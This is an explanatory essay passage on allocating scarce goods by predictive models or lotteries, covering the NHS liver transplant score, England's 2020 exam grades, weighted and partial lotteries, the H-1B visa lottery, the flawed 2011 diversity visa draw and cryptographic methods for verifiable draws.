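TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites health service figures, reported by the BBC in 2023, showing that younger people waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. A Birmingham liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. That was an overstatement, since 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes, according to NHS Blood and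 Transplant. But we can't tell whether 133 was a fair share without knowing how many people of that age were waiting and how ill they were.

The software had a problem with cancer as well as age. It predicted that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than similar patients who did not have cancer. Patients with cancer therefore rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, until a revision in 2022. The prediction may have gone wrong because the developers used separate data for the two groups, and the cancer patients in their records may have been younger or healthier in other ways.

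Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis, found out by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Her doctors could not override the score, and she could not appeal against her place in the order. Patients could appeal at an earlier stage. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* reports that between 2011 and 2020 the panel approved 128 of 149 requests to admit people who fell outside the usual criteria for the waiting list.

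The scheme is now changing. A review committee proposed that the score stop using age as an unadjusted variable and measure need more broadly, including quality of life. It also proposed a simpler design, a calculator that patients could use and an appeals process for priority. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in their twenties or thirties, welcomed the draft in its September 2025 response, *NLOS*, but complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead work to implement its proposals. Rowe had co-written *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a critique of the score published in *The Lancet* in 2023. The existing score was still ranking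 patients that autumn, while NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians studied what the changes would do, according to the agency's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025).

### A draw and two models compared

| | A well-run draw | 2020 exam grades | Liver score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Only what decides who is in the pool, plus a birthday in the draft | A teacher's ranking and grade, and other students' past results | 21 facts about the patient |
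| Verdict on the person | None | A grade that employers and universities read as ability | An estimate of how much the patient would gain |
| Equal treatment in the pool | Equal chances, or published odds | One formula, but more weight on teachers' grades in small classes | One formula, which gave younger patients lower scores |
| A rule that a layperson can grasp | Yes | In outline | The aim, but hardly the calculation |
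| Resistance to influence | High, if the mixing is sound | Depends on teachers' honesty | Depends on hospitals' data |
| Who answers for the result | Whoever set the pool and ran the draw | Ministers, Ofqual, exam boards and schools, each for a part | NHS Blood and Transplant and its advisers |

A model depends much more on the people who supply its data than a draw does. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025), transplant centres have to send regular updates on every patient because the software ranks people by their latest results. A late form can leave a patient in the wrong place in the ranking even if nobody is cheating. Lawyers value random selection partly because it avoids this dependence. *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (Stern, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) describes its purpose as shielding important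 decisions from spurious influences. A teacher can move a favorite student up a ranking but can't influence a draw.

The software can also change without anyone intending it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that a September 2019 update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally altered the liver scheme. For about a week, an untested change affected how many patients appeared in the ranking. The 1940 draft lottery had similar faults, with broken capsules and missing numbers, but the people in the room could see them.

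The most important difference in the table concerns equal treatment, because people can agree on what it means for a draw. Every man in the pool should have the same chance, so in 1969 anyone with a list of the results could work out that December's numbers were too low. There is no such agreed standard for a model. Ofqual looked at students' backgrounds and found no evidence that its process had introduced bias, while its critics looked at types of school and could point to the figures for private schools. Both were right about their own numbers. The United States has had similar trouble with its own liver scores. It revised one of them to treat women more fairly, but *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* finds that women on the waiting list still survive less often than men. Before anyone can call a model impartial, somebody has to decide which groups should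 fare equally, and in what respect.

Responsibility is also easier to trace in a lottery. In the 1969 draft lottery, two men packed the capsules, and the agency that employed them ran the draw. For the 2020 exam grades, the minister set the aim, Ofqual designed the model, teachers supplied the rankings and exam boards did the calculations. Ofqual's chair apologised for "our part in this."

Laypeople can follow a draw from start to finish, while Ofqual's explanation of its model runs to more than 300 pages, although the basic idea fits into three steps. Length alone isn't a decisive objection, since few patients understand the chemistry of their medicines either. But patients can usually ask a doctor, and Meredith's doctors understood the score no better than she did.

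### What a draw throws away

Supporters of models can accept that models differ from lotteries and argue that the differences count in a model's favor. A draw among everyone waiting for a liver would give a patient with weeks to live the same chance as one who could wait for years. Some patients would die as a result, and Broome, Stone and Elster would all object to a plain draw here.

Narayanan and colleagues want institutions to reject predictive software in many cases, but they think it may be justified for transplants, because people's health is much easier to predict than who will commit a crime. Thousands of people may need an organ and decisions have to be quick, so a committee can't discuss each patient. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* adds that better predictions make it practical to consider how much patients would benefit, whereas older formulas mostly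 measured urgency.

Developers can test a model on past cases before anybody's life depends on it. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, did this for the liver score. They built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Using records that had not been used to build either model, they simulated who would have received each liver and counted the deaths and the years of life. Combining the models gave the best results. In the first two years of the real scheme, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients survived just as well after their transplants.

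Software can also make values easier to argue about. A post on a BMJ blog about medical ethics points out that people have to state their values, and how much weight each one gets, to use an algorithm. Someone who dislikes the five-year limit can ask for a different one, while a surgeon who vaguely preferred older patients might never have admitted it. Many people also prefer judgement to chance, as most parents did in the tutoring survey.

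This case is strong, and for allocating livers it is stronger than the case for a plain lottery. But each part of it is weaker than it looks.

A model measures need only as its developers have defined it. The liver score measured benefit over five years, and Narayanan and colleagues think this limit meant it measured little except how soon patients would die without a transplant. They suspect that any fall in deaths after 2018 was partly because the scheme also became national, which sent livers to very ill patients in regions that had been short of them. Later figures from NHS Blood and Transplant are less impressive than the early ones. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent. These figures don't show a lasting improvement, though the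 pandemic disrupted some of those years, so they don't prove that the score failed.

Testing a model on past cases shows how well it will work only if future cases resemble them. Ofqual tested its grading model on results from 2019, and in 51 of 55 A-level subjects more than 90 percent of the predictions came within one grade of the actual result. This is a loose standard, because a student can lose a university place over a single grade. Ofqual also had to guess how generous teachers would be, because teachers' estimates had never decided grades on this scale. Its simulation put the extra share of grades at A or above at 4.4 percentage points for Latin and 5.0 for German. In the real results, which used a slightly different group of students, the extra share was 19.7 points for Latin and 15.8 for German.

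People's preference for judgement also depends on what they know about it. Many of the parents who chose the tutoring algorithm turned against it when they learned whom it overlooked. Rankings also encourage overconfidence, because they place one person above another however uncertain the difference between them is. Jain and colleagues make this argument against fixed rankings in general.

Most importantly, people who defend a model by its accuracy can no longer defend it by comparing it to a lottery. Nobody has to explain a lottery's result to the loser, because the draw ignored everything about her, but a model is worth using because it takes facts about her into account. Supporters who compare a model to a perceptive doctor rather than a neutral lottery therefore owe people what a good doctor owes them, including an explanation and a willingness to reconsider.

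Institutions can also combine judgement with chance. The liver scheme includes a draw because its designers had to share livers between patients with common liver diseases and patients with rarer conditions, known as variant syndromes. The software sends about one liver in ten at random to patients with variant syndromes, which came to 491 of 4,910 in the period the agency analysed. This seems to follow Elster's advice to use judgement where officials can compare claims and chance where they would struggle to.

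### Criteria that no legislature chose

German lawyers asked whether parliament may leave the selection of soldiers to chance when a constitutional doctrine requires it to decide essential matters itself. The doctrine seems harder to reconcile with selection by a trained model than with a lottery.

A parliament that orders a draw knows what it is delegating, because once it has fixed the pool and the odds, nobody else has anything to decide about the candidates. Fuchs complains that such a parliament has avoided giving reasons for choosing one man over another. That may be true, but no other body substitutes its own reasons. By contrast, a model trained on past records chooses between people on particular grounds, and some of those grounds may come from patterns in the data that nobody in parliament, or even the ministry, considered.

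The preference for older liver patients arose in this way, without a vote and with no sign that anybody wanted it. The agency set up a working group in November 2013 to compare ways of offering livers. According to the allocation policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, doctors and other specialists on its Liver Advisory Group agreed the rules and discussed the principles at annual meetings with patient groups. The process was careful and more open than many, but the choice of five years, made for the sake of the data, also determined how much a young person's later life would count.

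Rules that officials write by hand are less of a problem. If a law grants a benefit to everyone below a certain income, a program that checks incomes only applies what the legislature chose. The 2020 grading model falls in between. A minister set its aim, and officials chose its main principle and consulted on it, but they accepted the advantage for small classes as a side effect without knowing how large it would be.

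Legislatures delegate all the time, and it would be absurd for members of parliament to vote on how much a blood test should count. The older British formula for liver disease didn't come from parliament either. Britain also has no equivalent of the German doctrine, so nobody could have challenged the liver score on that ground. But a legislature could leave the calculation to specialists and still decide the questions that determine whose claim is stronger, such as whether a score should count five years or a lifetime, whether age may matter, and how large a gap between groups is too large. Narayanan and colleagues similarly argue that medicine should adopt the aim of maximizing total benefit only through a democratic process, not because total benefit is convenient to calculate.

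Voters might not like the result any better. A score that counted whole lifetimes would have sent Ruth's liver to Tom, and patients over sixty would have had good reason to protest. But they could have complained to the people who chose that score and voted against them.

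## Should a model's ranking end in a random draw?

The British liver scheme combines a ranking with a small draw. Jain and colleagues think institutions should often use a draw too when software allocates something scarce, such as job interviews or training courses, leaving some of the places to chance instead of giving them all to the people with the highest scores.

One reason to use a draw is Broome's view that someone whose claim is slightly weaker than the winner's should still get a chance. Another is that allocating places by score alone treats the scores as more certain than they are. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still rank the same person very differently, and a single extra record in the training data can change someone's score. Finally, if many institutions rank people in the same way, the same people can be rejected everywhere. The last two reasons don't depend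 on Broome's theory.

### Ten employers, one model

Kathleen Creel had already made the argument about repeated rejection with Deborah Hellman. They start from the surprising claim that a single employer who chooses arbitrarily does not wrong the people he turns down. Suppose he interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces. A rejected applicant can complain that he would have found better workers another way, but he doesn't owe it to her to look after his own interests. He would wrong her if he rejected her for her race, or if he advertised other criteria and let her rely on them.

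If every employer in the field uses the shoelace rule, however, the applicant can't find work anywhere in it. Shutting someone out of a whole field requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that picks good workers may not be justified, since its only merit is that it helps the employers. Creel and Hellman therefore care less about removing arbitrary rules than about stopping every employer from using the same one.

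Their argument covers private employers and lenders. But a government may owe people reasons even for a single decision, as the German lawyers argued about the draft.

Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use hiring software from one supplier, HireVue. The companies may use different versions, but those versions are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Breaking up the supplier might not help much, because rival firms often train their models on the same data. Ordinary fairness tests can miss these shared mistakes, since a model can treat men and women equally well on average and still misjudge the same woman every time.

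Suppose ten employers use the same model, and it wrongly rejects an applicant close to the cut-off. All ten reject her. If each employer instead held its own draw among borderline applicants, with a 30 percent chance of success, her chance of being rejected by all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent.

Separate draws spread the same number of interviews across more applicants. If ten employers each have 30 interviews for the same 100 borderline applicants, there are 300 interviews, an average of three per applicant. When all ten employers use one model, 30 people get ten interviews each and the other 70 get none. When each employer holds its own draw, only about three people get none. The employers probably gain too, because they no longer all interview the same 30 people.

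This calculation assumes that the draws are independent. If the supplier ran one draw for all its clients, an applicant would again have a 70 percent chance of losing everywhere. Even with independent draws, if the chance at each employer were 10 percent, about 35 percent of borderline applicants would lose all ten. An applicant whom the model has wrongly placed far below the cut-off never enters a draw.

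### When officials know the claims

Jain and colleagues first imagine that officials know the strength of everyone's claim exactly, as a number c between 0 and 1. There are n people and k places, and officials hand out the places one at a time. In each round, a person's chance of getting the next place is

w = c ÷ C

where C is the sum of the claims of everyone still waiting.

Ada, Ben and Cleo are competing for two places, with claims of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The claims add up to 1.6, so Ada's chance of the first place is 0.8 ÷ 1.6, or 50 percent. Ben's is 37.5 percent and Cleo's is 12.5 percent. If Ada wins, Ben and Cleo remain, with chances of 75 and 25 percent for the second place. Over both rounds, Ada has about an 87 percent chance of a place, Ben 80 percent and Cleo 33 percent.

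Ada's claim is four times as strong as Cleo's, but her chance is less than three times as high, because nobody can win twice. When there are several places, this method therefore gives weak claims a better chance than Broome's idea of proportion, which would give Ada 100 percent, Ben 75 and Cleo 25. Jain and colleagues' formal definition of a fair lottery is less strict than proportion. It requires that a stronger claim bring a better chance in every round and that every claim bring some chance. An equal lottery fails the first requirement, and direct allocation fails the second.

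They accept that a full weighted lottery can go badly wrong, because a much weaker claim might beat a stronger one. They therefore also propose a partial lottery, in which officials give k − k′ places to the strongest claims and hold a weighted draw for the remaining k′ places among the n′ people closest to the cut-off. For example, with 40 applicants and ten places, the top five would get in directly, and those ranked 6th to 15th would draw for the other five places. Ritzen's compromise for Dutch medical schools, with direct entry for an average of 8 and a lottery for the rest, was a cruder version of the same idea.

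Jain and colleagues measure repeated rejection by the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every institution turns down. In one simulation, the claims followed a bell curve, a quarter of the people got places, and each institution measured claims with a little error. A partial lottery for half the places reduced the expected benefit by about 2 percent. With more than two institutions, it also cut the exclusion rate by more than a fifth. This is a real improvement but much smaller than in the ten-employer example, presumably because many of the people whom everyone rejects are too far from the cut-off to enter the draw. The loss in expected benefit grew disproportionately as more of the places were drawn by lot, and it was also larger when places were scarcer.

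### When the scores are only estimates

Real institutions have to estimate people's claims. Jain and colleagues tested their methods on Swiss records from 2003, covering 78,294 unemployed people who had not received help such as training. They treated the risk of staying out of work for at least a year as a person's claim to help. Overall, 44 percent stayed out of work that long, compared with about 63 percent of the quarter that models rated most at risk.

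The simplest approach is to treat the models' scores as true claims and hold the partial lottery described above. Drawing for half the places this way lowered the 63 percent by 0.8 points, or eight people per thousand places. An equal lottery would have been right 44 percent of the time, so the models' advantage over it shrank by about 4 percent.

Another approach uses disagreement between models to decide who enters the draw:

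1. Train 11 copies of the model, each on a random half of the training data.
2. Give places directly to everyone whom all 11 copies rank among the top k.
3. Hold a weighted draw for the remaining places among people whom at least one copy put there. Someone whom four copies chose has a weight of 4/11.

The table compares this approach with direct allocation and with a draw near the cut-off for the same share of the places. The last three columns show the percentage of chosen people who stayed out of work for at least a year.

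| Kind of model | Places decided by draw | Direct allocation | Draw where copies disagree | Draw near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of facts) | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Single decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

Drawing lots where the copies disagreed made the selections only very slightly worse with the first two models. A single decision tree is much less stable, so its copies disagreed about most of the places, and the draws worsened the selections more.

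A third method is for unusual people, such as someone with a rare work history, about whom a model has little to go on. Software flags the most unusual fifth of the population, and any places that would have gone to people in this group are shared out by a draw in which everyone in the group has an equal chance. Only about 2 percent of the places went into this draw. With 1,000 people and 250 places, that means five places for 200 people, or a 2.5 percent chance each, compared with 25 percent for the average person, so the method seems mostly symbolic.

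Another, more general weakness of the Swiss test is that it measures how well a method finds people who will stay unemployed, but a training course might do more good for somebody else. Jain and colleagues suggest that the benefit lost by randomizing may be illusory, because nobody knows people's true claims. That may be true in some cases, but the losses in the Swiss test are real by its own measure, because they are based on what happened to people rather than on the models' predictions.

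Creel and Hellman had recommended a slightly different method, in which an institution keeps several roughly equally accurate models and picks one at random for each decision. This is attractive because everyone who wins has been chosen for a reason, since one of the models rated them highly. But *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) found that choosing among equally accurate models worked less well than hoped when places were limited. In its case study, a draw near the cut-off did better on every measure of fairness and lowered the expected benefit by only about 1 percent. This favors the simpler method, although it is a single case study.

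### Drawing within the margin of error

An institution can use chance sensibly with a single model. It can estimate how far a score is likely to be off, accept everyone clearly above the cut-off, reject everyone clearly below it, and draw lots among the rest. If the cut-off is 70 and scores are typically off by three points, the draw might include everyone from 67 to 73.

Scores within the margin of error still tell us something about which applicant is better. Suppose one applicant has 71 and another has 69, and each score has a standard error of three points. The standard error of the difference is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and we know nothing else about the applicants, there is a 68 percent chance that the one with 71 is better. A draw would choose the better applicant only half the time. The institution's loss from using a draw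 is small because the two applicants are probably close.

Research funders have tried lotteries of this kind for grant proposals, which reviewers find hard to rank. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme and work on combining a ranking with a lottery at the Swiss National Science Foundation. It also cites a study of a German funding line that held its lottery before peer review. The study found greater representation of women and lower estimated costs. The October plan for the German draft also put the lottery first, with a similar aim.

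The best-known evidence on applicants' views is a survey that Mengyao Liu and colleagues published in 2020, which *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) cites. It covered researchers who had applied for Explorer Grants from New Zealand's Health Research Council, which awarded some of these grants by lottery. Of the 126 who answered, 63 percent found a lottery acceptable for these grants and 25 percent did not. For other kinds of grant, 40 percent found it acceptable and 37 percent did not. Several respondents said they would accept a lottery once the council had removed ineligible proposals and funded the outstanding ones.

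These researchers supported lotteries much more than the public did in the vaccine survey, perhaps because many of them have reviewed proposals and know how little the good ones differ. But only 39 percent of those invited replied, and support was higher among respondents who had won funding.

### The American work visa

The largest recent experiment with a weighted lottery is the one for the H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire foreign workers for jobs that require a degree. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with an advanced degree from an American university, and employers have asked for more than that for over a decade. Until this year, officials chose workers by an equal draw that gave each a chance of just under 30 percent.

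In December 2025 the government replaced the equal draw with a weighted lottery. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) gives each worker between one and four entries, depending on how the offered salary compares with pay in the same occupation and area. The rule took effect on 27 February 2026, in time for the spring draw. The table shows the department's projected odds and the results for clients of Manifest Law, an immigration law firm.

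| Wage level | Entries | Projected chance | Manifest clients' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (lowest) | 1 | 15.3% | 24.5% |
| II | 2 | 30.6% | 50.0% |
| III | 3 | 45.9% | 69.2% |
| IV (highest) | 4 | 61.2% | 65.2% |

The projected chances are in the exact ratio 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, so the department seems to have simply multiplied the chance for one entry by the number of entries. That overstates the benefit of extra entries, for the same reason that Ada's chance was less than four times Cleo's. If one entry gives a 15.3 percent chance, four give 1 − 0.847⁴, or about 49 percent. An accurate forecast would have been a little lower at the top and a little higher at the bottom.

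In 2021 the department issued a rule to rank workers by wage level without any element of chance. A federal court threw the rule out because the department had issued it improperly, and did not decide whether ranking itself was lawful. The department now says that ranking would have left little or no opportunity for entry-level workers, some of whom are highly skilled. This resembles Broome's objection to direct allocation, although the department mostly describes the opportunity as belonging to employers, not workers.

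The new rule drew 2,731 public comments, and its critics disagreed about whether it left too little to chance or too much. Some commenters praised the equal draw for treating everyone alike and called the new system "pay-to-play". Another complained that somebody offered $300,000 a year still could not be sure of a visa. The department answered that the equal draw had been unfair to American workers whose wages it held down and to employers who offered high pay and lost the draw.

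The strongest criticism is of the weights. In an example from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025), a think tank, an exercise physiologist earning $55,000 in Jacksonville, Florida, would get four entries because that salary is high for the job in that city, while a software developer earning $155,000 in San Francisco would get only one. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, calculated in *High-Skilled Immigration* that the lottery would raise the median salary of selected workers by just 3 percent, from $92,000 to $95,000. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Impact of Higher Prevailing Wages on the H-1B Visa Lottery* (2026) puts the rise in average pay at about 10 percent. The two forecasts may not conflict, because a few very high salaries can raise an average without moving the median much.

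Someone also has to decide where one wage level ends and the next begins. The Labor Department currently sets the four levels at roughly the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of pay, and it has proposed raising wage requirements. If the thresholds rise, a worker could lose an entry even if her salary and the lottery rule stay the same.

The first results look good for the government, but nobody can yet tell how much the weights achieved on their own. According to the Miami Herald's *H-1B Visa Applications Drop 38 Percent as USCIS Favors Master's Degrees* (2026), only 17.7 percent of the selected workers were in the lowest wage category, and 71.5 percent had an advanced American degree, up from 57 percent a year earlier. But registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600, and a smaller pool improves everybody's odds. Immigration lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins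 Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026) blamed the fall mainly on a new $100,000 charge for workers hired from abroad. The charge favored graduates already in the United States, so it probably explains much of the rise in American degrees too.

The charge may not last. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled against it in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that a second judge blocked it that autumn. Neither ruling concerned the weights, and no court appears to have ruled on them. If the charge disappears before the next draw, employers may register many more workers, which would lower the odds again.

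### When a draw is the wrong answer

A random draw does the most harm when a model's scores are informative and the stakes are high. With donor livers, even a draw near the cut-off could lead to a death if the scores are still informative at that point. The proposal is much more convincing for job interviews or research grants, where a slightly worse choice does little harm and the person who loses can try elsewhere.

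Jain and colleagues also rule out random draws in whole areas. A court should not randomize verdicts, because acquittals are not scarce and each defendant is entitled to a judgement on his own case. The same reasoning applies to England's exam grades, which were not scarce either.

Officials may also find chance hard to defend, as the tutoring survey and Vernooy's case suggest. A partial lottery avoids a scandal like hers because the best applicants get in directly. It creates a smaller problem at the bottom of the band, where an applicant who scores 66 is left out of a draw that someone with 67 may win. But that applicant loses only a chance of a place, while under direct allocation someone can lose the place itself by a single point.

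The most serious worry is that institutions will use a draw to excuse a poor model. An employer whose software judges people by their bookshelves could add a lottery and tell rejected applicants that everyone near the cut-off had a fair chance. Creel and Hellman reply that employers have their own reasons to improve their tools, and that until they do, it is better to spread the mistakes than to let them fall on the same people. That is reasonable, but an employer has less reason to improve a tool if rejected applicants can't tell whether the software or the draw turned them down.

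Using a draw where copies of a model disagree offers some protection against this, because an unstable model leaves many places to the draw. An institution that had to publish a figure like the decision tree's 74 percent would have trouble claiming that its software reliably picked the right people. But the method does not catch errors that all the copies share. Every copy of the tutoring algorithm in Johnson and Zhang's survey would probably have overlooked the children who had changed districts, so those children would never have reached the draw.

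## How can the public check that a draw or a model was run as promised?

When a computer runs a draw, the losers usually have to trust that it picked at random. In 2011 the US State Department's computer failed to pick winners at random in the diversity visa lottery, which gives people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States a chance to settle there. Each year the department picks about 100,000 winners, who can then apply for 50,000 visas. According to the State Department, the 2012 lottery, drawn in 2011, attracted 14,768,658 valid entries, covering 19.7 million people including spouses and children.

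### The visa lottery of 2011

The regulations set out three steps. Software numbered the entries from each world region, roughly in order of arrival. Another program then had to put the numbers in random order, and the department would take as many as it needed from the top of each list. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012) that the second program, which was new that year, "didn't randomize." It left the entries in their original order, so 98 percent of the winners had entered on 5 or 6 October 2010, the first two days of a month-long period. The other 2 percent won because the database, which was receiving more than one entry a second, sometimes left gaps on the hard drive and later filled them with newer entries.

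The State Department posted the results on 1 May 2011. *Smirnov v. Clinton*, the earlier ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, records that 1,962,931 people looked up their results and 22,316 learned that they had won. Some winners quit their jobs, sold land or got married so that a partner could come too. Members of the public then pointed out that many winners had applied on the same two days. The department took the results offline on 5 May. In its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011), it blamed a computer error, voided the results and promised a new draw from the original entries.

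The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) traces the failure to the November 2010 decision to drop a commercial statistics program that had worked for years. A contractor wrote the replacement and tested only whether it picked the right number of people in total and from each region. Nobody tested whether the order was random, and the independent testing team took no part.

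Some of the 22,316 sued to make the department honor the first draw. District judge Amy Berman Jackson called the error "a blunder of enormous proportions", according to Courthouse News' *Class Case Over Green Card Lottery Dismissed*. But she dismissed the case on 14 July, because the law guaranteed every entrant an equal chance and millions of others had followed the rules too. The department published the second results the next day. About one entry in 148 won, so only about 150 of the 22,316 could expect to win again. In 2012 the appeals court upheld the dismissal and said that restoring the first winners would be at least as unfair to the winners of the second draw.

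After the flawed draft lottery of 1969, the government let the numbers stand. The visa case suggests that a government can cancel a draw even after people have made plans around it, at least where the law requires randomness and winners gain only the right to apply. But the power to redraw also makes cheating easy, since a dishonest official can keep redrawing until the person they favor wins.

### Why a computer is harder to trust than a bowl

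Software that works properly shuffles millions of entries far better than anyone can stir capsules, but it gives the public less reason for confidence. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains why. A machine that tumbles balls produces only a few results per hour, while a computer can produce thousands or millions in minutes. An official who wanted his cousin to win a visa could rerun the program until her name came up, which would take about 148 runs on average, and the final list would still look random.

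Publishing the program's source code would not expose someone who rigged the draw. The visa software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who ran it again would get different winners and could not tell whether it had produced the announced list. The computer's logs are also weak evidence, because someone with access can rewrite them. Insiders have rigged computer draws before. An employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for American states, installed software on the system that made the draws and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

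Suspicion can also hurt honest winners. Kroll and colleagues note that people who win an American visa may face reprisals because others assume the United States picked them for secretly helping it.

### A draw that anyone can check

Cryptographers have a remedy, which relies on digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. If anybody changes one letter of the file, the fingerprint changes too. It is not practical to make a different file with the same fingerprint, or to work backwards from the fingerprint to a file whose contents are hard to guess. Kroll and colleagues compare publishing one to depositing a sealed envelope. An agency could use fingerprints to run a draw as follows:

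1. The agency gives each entrant a receipt with a random code. When entries close, it publishes the fingerprint of the list of codes.
2. It picks a long secret number and publishes the fingerprint of that number.
3. At a time fixed in advance, a public source produces a random value, for example from numbered balls drawn in front of an audience.
4. The agency joins the secret number, the public value and an entrant's code, and computes the fingerprint of the combination. Read as a number, this is the entrant's score. It does the same for every entrant, and the lowest score ranks first.
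5. It publishes the secret number and the list of codes. Anyone can check both against the earlier fingerprints and recompute every score.

The computer scientist Ed Felten, one of Kroll's co-authors, proposed a similar method for choosing which air travelers to search. In Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012), the agency commits to a secret value before the checkpoint opens, and skeptical travelers can verify the selections at the end of the day.

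Suppose Dina, Emil and Farah are competing for one visa, and the lowest score wins. Their scores are 712, 184 and 530, so Emil wins. Farah is the niece of the official in charge, who wants her to win instead.

| What someone might try | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| The official removes Emil from the list after the draw | The list no longer matches its published fingerprint |
| The official tries new secret numbers until Farah has the lowest score | He published the fingerprint of his secret number before the public value existed |
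| The official chooses a lucky secret number in advance | Without the public value, he can't tell which secret numbers are lucky, and Farah's chance is one in three with any of them |
| Farah's friend, who runs the ball machine, fixes the public value | The friend doesn't know the secret number, so she can't tell which value would help |
| The official simply announces that Farah has won | Anyone can recompute the scores |

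One honest source of chance is enough to make a draw fair, as with Tukey's two coins, but the official and the friend could still cheat by working together. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest mixing in more sources, including a number that each applicant enters on the form. Using several sources also helps because people distrust different ones. In a draw with balls, someone could put certain balls in a freezer beforehand and pick out the cold ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes random numbers for anyone to use, but some people avoid them because the National Security Agency very probably exploited a weakness in one of the institute's standards.

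The official could still cheat after the balls are drawn. He is the first to know who has won, and he could claim to have lost the secret number and ask to start again. If he gets away with this once when Farah loses, Farah's chance rises from 1/3 to 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3), or 56 percent. Kroll and colleagues would let an oversight body punish an agency that cannot produce its secret number. Leaving a copy with a court beforehand would be simpler.

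The other weakness is that the official can add fake entrants before the list closes. Adding three would cut each real entrant's chance from one in three to one in six, and if a fake entrant won, the official could give the visa to anyone he liked. Checking the fingerprints would not reveal this, because they would all match. Kroll and colleagues point to methods from secure electronic voting that address this problem, which they admit is technically difficult.

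This procedure would have exposed the 2011 error immediately, because the announced winners would not have matched the recomputed scores. Entrants noticed that error anyway because it was crude. They would probably not have noticed a program that gave a few thousand people slightly better odds. As Tukey said of the draft, people can learn little about a process from a single result.

### From draws to decision rules

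Kroll and colleagues want to extend these checks to software that decides by rule. Their standard, procedural regularity, requires an institution to fix its rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, apply the same rule to everyone and be able to reproduce each decision. If the rule uses chance, no interested party may control the random numbers.

A bank could not meet this standard by publishing everything. Its applicants' finances are private, its scoring rule may be a trade secret, and some applicants would game the rule if they could read it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem by letting someone show that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing the information. In the textbook example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without learning how much the other owns.

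A bank could use such a proof for loan applications. It would publish a fingerprint of its scoring rule before any applications arrived. For each applicant, it would then produce a fingerprint of her data, a fingerprint of the decision, and a proof that the fingerprinted rule, applied to her data, gives that decision. Two applicants could compare the rule's fingerprint to confirm that the bank had used the same rule for both. If one of them sued, a court could order the bank to hand over the rule and the data, and check that they matched the fingerprints.

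Fixing the rule early makes it harder to target a particular person, but not impossible. Kroll and colleagues observe that a tax office could single out many individuals by giving extra weight to one combination of postal code, sex and birth month. An official with a grudge could write that into the rule before the tax returns came in, and the office could still truthfully prove that it had applied the same rule to everybody. Somebody outside the office therefore has to read the rule as well.

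### What a proof leaves open

Proving that an institution followed its rule doesn't show that the rule is good. Ofqual could have proved that it ran its announced grading model on every A-level student in 2020, and NHS Blood and Transplant could have proved that its liver score counted five years of life for both Ruth and Tom. Neither proof would have addressed the complaints, which were about the rules themselves. A fingerprint would have helped with a different fault in the liver scheme, the accidental software change of 2019, because the altered program would no longer have matched it.

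A proof also cannot detect wrong data. An assessor once recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, and a proof would have confirmed that the software calculated correctly from that entry.

Kroll and colleagues suggest that institutions could also prove facts about fairness, for example that an applicant's credit score would be the same if the software had recorded her as a man. Such a test is useful but easy to pass, because a program can ignore sex and still put women at a disadvantage. In their example, employers consider how long people stay in their jobs, and women who leave to have children lower the average for women. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, argues that technical tools cannot prevent discrimination on their own because its causes often lie outside the code, in society. The two sides partly agree, since Kroll and colleagues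 also say that procedural regularity does not make a policy good.

### Proofs for large models

A proof takes more computation for a larger model. Many models that select people are small; the liver score, for example, uses only 28 facts. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for proving a lender's fairness figures to bank examiners, cites a system that can prove such figures for models with tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while large language models have billions.

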